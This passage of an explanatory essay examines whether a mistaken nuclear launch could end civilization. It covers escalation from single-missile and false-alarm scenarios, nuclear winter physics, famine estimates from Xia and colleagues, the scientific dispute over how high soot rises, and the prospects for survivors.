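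No treaty now limits the two largest arsenals. New START expired in February 2026, although Russian officials said they would keep to its limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. (The Federation's figures are higher because it counts the weapons stored at bomber bases.)

### One missile, a salvo and a full exchange

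A single missile fired by accident or without authority could kill several million people if its warheads hit several crowded cities, but it could not cause a nuclear winter by itself. A missile carries between one and about ten warheads. In one scenario from a 2022 study of nuclear war and famine by the climate scientist Lili Xia and her colleagues, 250 warheads of 100 kilotons each, about seven times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, kill 127 million people directly in India and Pakistan, or about 500,000 per warhead. Each warhead also puts about 150,000 tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, so ten would produce 1.5 million tonnes, less than a third of the smallest amount that Xia's team studied.

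A country hit by one mistakenly launched missile would have little military reason to hurry, because one missile cannot destroy a large arsenal. Its leaders could telephone the other government before deciding how to respond. The government that had lost control of the missile would want to admit the mistake at once. Even a leader who felt obliged to retaliate might fire only a few warheads. According to Danilevich, the Soviet General Staff was preparing for this kind of limited retaliation by the early 1980s.

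This restraint might fail if Russian officers feared that a single missile was meant to blind their radars, as they had reason to fear in 1995. Its explosion would also give Russian leaders the confirmation of an attack that they normally wait for, and an explosion near Moscow might set off Perimeter if somebody had switched it on.

If a false alarm led to a launch, it would probably involve many missiles. A president who believed that hundreds of missiles were coming would probably fire many of the roughly 400 that the United States keeps in silos. Russian satellites and radars would then both detect a real attack. American officials could call Moscow to explain that the launch was a mistake, but they could not stop the missiles, and a deliberate attacker would offer the same explanation.

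Such a war might still stop short of attacking cities. The American missiles would probably be aimed at silos, bases and command posts, and Russia could choose similar targets. Each country would still have submarines able to destroy the other's cities, which would give both a reason to stop. But warheads that destroyed command posts might also kill the people who could order a halt, and many military targets are close to cities. Xia and her colleagues warn that escalation may be very difficult to limit once a nuclear war starts. No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war, so there is no direct evidence for either view.

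The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) sets out four scenarios for future research, with 1, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads. It criticizes earlier studies for assuming that a state would use its whole arsenal, because using about half is more likely. About 4,000 warheads are deployed worldwide, so 2,000 is a reasonable figure for a full exchange between the United States and Russia.

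An exchange on that scale could cause mass death even if the climate did not change. Xia and her colleagues put the direct deaths in the largest war they modeled at 360 million. The atmospheric scientist Brian Toon writes in the abstract for a CISAC lecture, *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), that explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout. He adds that environmental changes and the breakdown of society could kill another ten times as many, but that these deaths are hard to predict.

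### How burning cities could cool the climate

The theory of nuclear winter explains how a war in the northern hemisphere could starve people in countries that no missile had hit:

1. The heat of a nuclear explosion sets fire to materials kilometers away. The blast puts out some of the flames but also starts new fires by breaking buildings open.
2. If there is enough to burn and the wind is light, the fires can merge into a firestorm, with a single column of hot air that draws in air from all sides.
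3. The column carries soot upwards. Rain soon washes out soot that stays below about 12 kilometers, but soot that reaches the stratosphere is above the weather and can stay there for years.
4. Sunlight heats the black particles and the air around them, so the smoke rises further and winds spread it around the world.
5. Less sunlight reaches the ground. The land cools quickly and the oceans more slowly, rainfall decreases, and crops have too little warmth to ripen.

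The smoke and nitrogen oxides would also destroy ozone, so more ultraviolet light would reach the ground. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of additional skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia. Estimates of deaths from famine are much higher.

Wildfires provide some evidence for the fourth step. Fires in Canada in 2017 and in Australia in 2019 and 2020 sent up between 300,000 and a million tonnes of smoke. Sunlight heated the smoke, which rose high into the stratosphere and stayed there for many months. But only about 2 percent of that smoke was soot, and forests burn differently from cities.

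Scientists first described nuclear winter in the early 1980s. Later government studies softened the most extreme forecasts but still expected catastrophic cooling after a war between the superpowers. In *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007), Alan Robock and colleagues revived the subject by modeling a much smaller war. They calculated that 100 Hiroshima-size bombs, with less than 0.03 percent of the explosive power of the world's arsenal, would cool the climate for years if used on cities in the subtropics.

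### How cooling could lead to famine

Xia, Robock, Toon and their colleagues combined models of the climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how much food each country would have in the second year after a war. They assumed that people would eat all the stored food in the first year.

| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Warheads | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
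| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first five rows describe wars between India and Pakistan. The last describes a war between Russia and a US-led alliance, with attacks on China as well. Peak average cooling over farmland ranges from 1.5 °C in the smallest war to 14.8 °C in the largest. The main farming regions could cool even more in summer. Tegmark reproduces an earlier calculation for 150 million tonnes of soot in which much of the American, European, Russian and Chinese farmland is about 20 °C colder for the first two summers.

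Worldwide, calories from the main crops fall by 7 percent over the first five years after the smallest war, a larger drop than any since records began in 1961. Calories fall by up to half after 47 million tonnes of soot, and by about 90 percent after 150 million tonnes. Fishing could not make up the difference, because wild fish from the sea supply only about 0.5 percent of the world's calories.

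The estimate of more than five billion deaths depends on what people would do as well as on the weather. Xia and her colleagues assumed that countries would stop trading food, that people would eat half of the grain that now feeds animals, and that each country would feed as many people as it could and give the others nothing. Stopping trade would by itself leave about 5 percent of the world's people without enough food, even with normal harvests. In the study, which used the 2010 population of 6.7 billion, that is about 350 million people, more than go without food after the smallest war. The figure in the table's first row therefore reflects the loss of trade at least as much as the effects of soot.

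If people shared food equally across the world, wasted none of it and ate all the grain that now feeds animals, there would be enough for everyone even after a war that put 47 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. Nobody expects governments to manage this after a nuclear war, so politics would largely determine how many people died in all but the largest war. After 150 million tonnes, even perfect sharing could not feed everyone.

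The study leaves out factors that could ease or worsen the famine. Farmers might switch to hardier crops, and factories might make food from wood or gas. But the crop model also omits killing frosts, extra ultraviolet light, radioactive contamination, and shortages of fuel and fertilizer.

A more serious problem with the largest scenario is that its 4,400 warheads are more than all nine nuclear-armed states have deployed, so the two sides would have to load many more from storage during the war. A war with 2,000 warheads would produce less soot, but perhaps not proportionally less. In the study, 500 warheads produce almost a third as much soot as 4,400 do, partly because they hit such crowded cities. If an attacker chose the cities with the most to burn, the first few hundred warheads would do most of the damage to the climate.

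### The dispute over how high the soot rises

Scientists mostly agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the Earth, but disagree about how much would get there.

Reisner and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, re-examined the scenario of a war between India and Pakistan with 100 small bombs. The researchers came from Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. When they put 5 million tonnes of soot at a height of 9 to 13 kilometers in their climate model, the simulated world cooled about as much as Robock had found. They then simulated the fires themselves, which produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the vast majority never rose above the weather. With the soot at these lower heights, the model produced no nuclear winter, and the much smaller effects on global temperature lasted five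 years at most.

Robock and other scientists replied that the simulated city had too little to burn and too much wind, that the simulation was too short, and that it left out the heat that water vapor releases when it condenses into clouds. This heat can push smoke higher, although rain from the same clouds can wash the soot out.

In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), Reisner and colleagues ran the model with more fuel and defended the wind speed and simulation length they had used. They accepted that the heat from clouds needed more research and that their simulation had not produced a firestorm. But they argued that a firestorm was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities because most buildings there are concrete.

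The amount of fuel is therefore especially important. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, a 2020 comparison of the two sides, also traces their opposite conclusions to their assumptions about the soot and the type of fire. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, tested a range of fuel loads in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020). When the fires burned 10 kilograms of fuel per square meter, the soot soon left the atmosphere and had no effect on the global climate. When they burned 160 kilograms per square meter and behaved like past urban firestorms, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the Earth for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies.

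Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies usually expect severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories usually doubt it. He thinks the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons has influenced their judgment. It may have, but the Livermore result partly supports the university scientists, which a simple version of his argument would not predict. Knowing a laboratory's interests also doesn't help us estimate how much fuel there is in a city such as Lahore.

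The National Academies' committee did not choose between the two sides. It did no modeling of its own and left out radioactive fallout. It found that uncertainty grows with every step from the explosions to the effects on society, and is especially large for the fires and human behavior. Researchers know little about how modern building materials and rubble burn, or whether firefighters could still do anything. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

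Some recent studies help in judging what soot in the stratosphere would do, but they cannot settle the dispute over whether it would rise that high, because they start with it already there. Piacente (2026), in *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia*, reports on a University of Exeter study that assumed a war on the border between Ukraine and Russia would put 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. It found that the northern hemisphere would cool by about 1 °C in the first year.

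The Los Alamos study is also a poor guide to a war between the United States and Russia, because it covered only 100 bombs of 15 kilotons. Many American and Russian warheads are more than six times as powerful, so each could set fire to a larger area and would be more likely to start a firestorm where there was enough to burn. But a warhead that exploded over a silo in the Montana grassland would produce little soot. Even if only a tenth of the soot in the largest scenario reached the stratosphere, that would be 15 million tonnes, close to the amount that leaves more than 900 million people without food in Xia's study. To rule out a climate disaster, the critics would have to be right that nearly all the soot would stay out of the stratosphere.

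### Whether the survivors would rebuild

Even the largest war in Xia's study would leave about 1.4 billion of 6.7 billion people with food, though this figure does not exclude everyone the war would kill directly. Australia and New Zealand would fare best. Many countries in the southern hemisphere might not be attacked, which would leave their schools, power stations and governments intact. Most of the soot would clear within a decade or so. Survivors anywhere could use the remaining books, tools and refined metal, so they would not have to rebuild from nothing.

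Hiroshima recovered with help from the rest of Japan and, later, trade with a rich world. After a large nuclear war, the countries that usually send aid would themselves be in ruins. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* argues that modern systems for food, water, energy, trade and finance depend closely on each other and are built for efficiency rather than resilience. Perrow would have called such systems complex and tightly coupled. Even a limited war could therefore cause failures far from any explosion and overwhelm governments when people needed them most.

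Australia could grow enough grain but still run short of imported fuel, medicines and spare parts. Xia and her colleagues expect large numbers of refugees there and in New Zealand. According to Piacente, the Exeter researchers found that about 40 percent of the long-lived radioactive material carried by the soot would fall in the southern hemisphere. A society that lost its industry for several generations would also find much of the easily reached oil and coal already used.

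The hopeful arguments are strongest for countries where a government survives and can ration food from the start, and weakest for northern countries, which would face the explosions, the cold and the loss of trade together. Collapse in much of the northern hemisphere is therefore easy to imagine after the largest war, but collapse in most of the world would probably also require the surviving southern governments to fail. No global civilization has ever collapsed, so there is no record from which to estimate how often one would recover.

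The claim that humanity would go extinct has much weaker support. Toon describes the asteroid impact of 66 million years ago, which wiped out about 75 percent of known species, as physically similar to nuclear winter but more extreme. Human extinction would require every group of survivors to die out, including farmers in New Zealand and people on remote islands who can fish.

### What the word "can" requires

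A mistaken launch can end civilization if a sequence of events connects the two and each event could happen with existing weapons and launch plans, even if the sequence is unlikely. A false alarm could convince a president to launch the silo missiles, and Russia, now under real attack, could retaliate. The war could spread to cities, and smoke from the burning cities could ruin several years of harvests. The survivors might then lose the institutions they needed to recover. A narrow computer would contribute only the false alarm.

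A mistaken launch could end civilization only through a series of uncertain steps, so that outcome is probably unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that a false alarm leads to a large mistaken launch once in 1,000 years on average. If half of such launches led to a full exchange, half of those exchanges put enough soot into the stratosphere to cause a global famine, and half of those famines ended civilization, the yearly risk would be 1 in 8,000. Over 50 years, the risk would be about 0.6 percent. Different guesses could easily make the figure ten times higher or lower. The risk would be zero only if one of these steps were impossible, and nobody has shown that any of them is.
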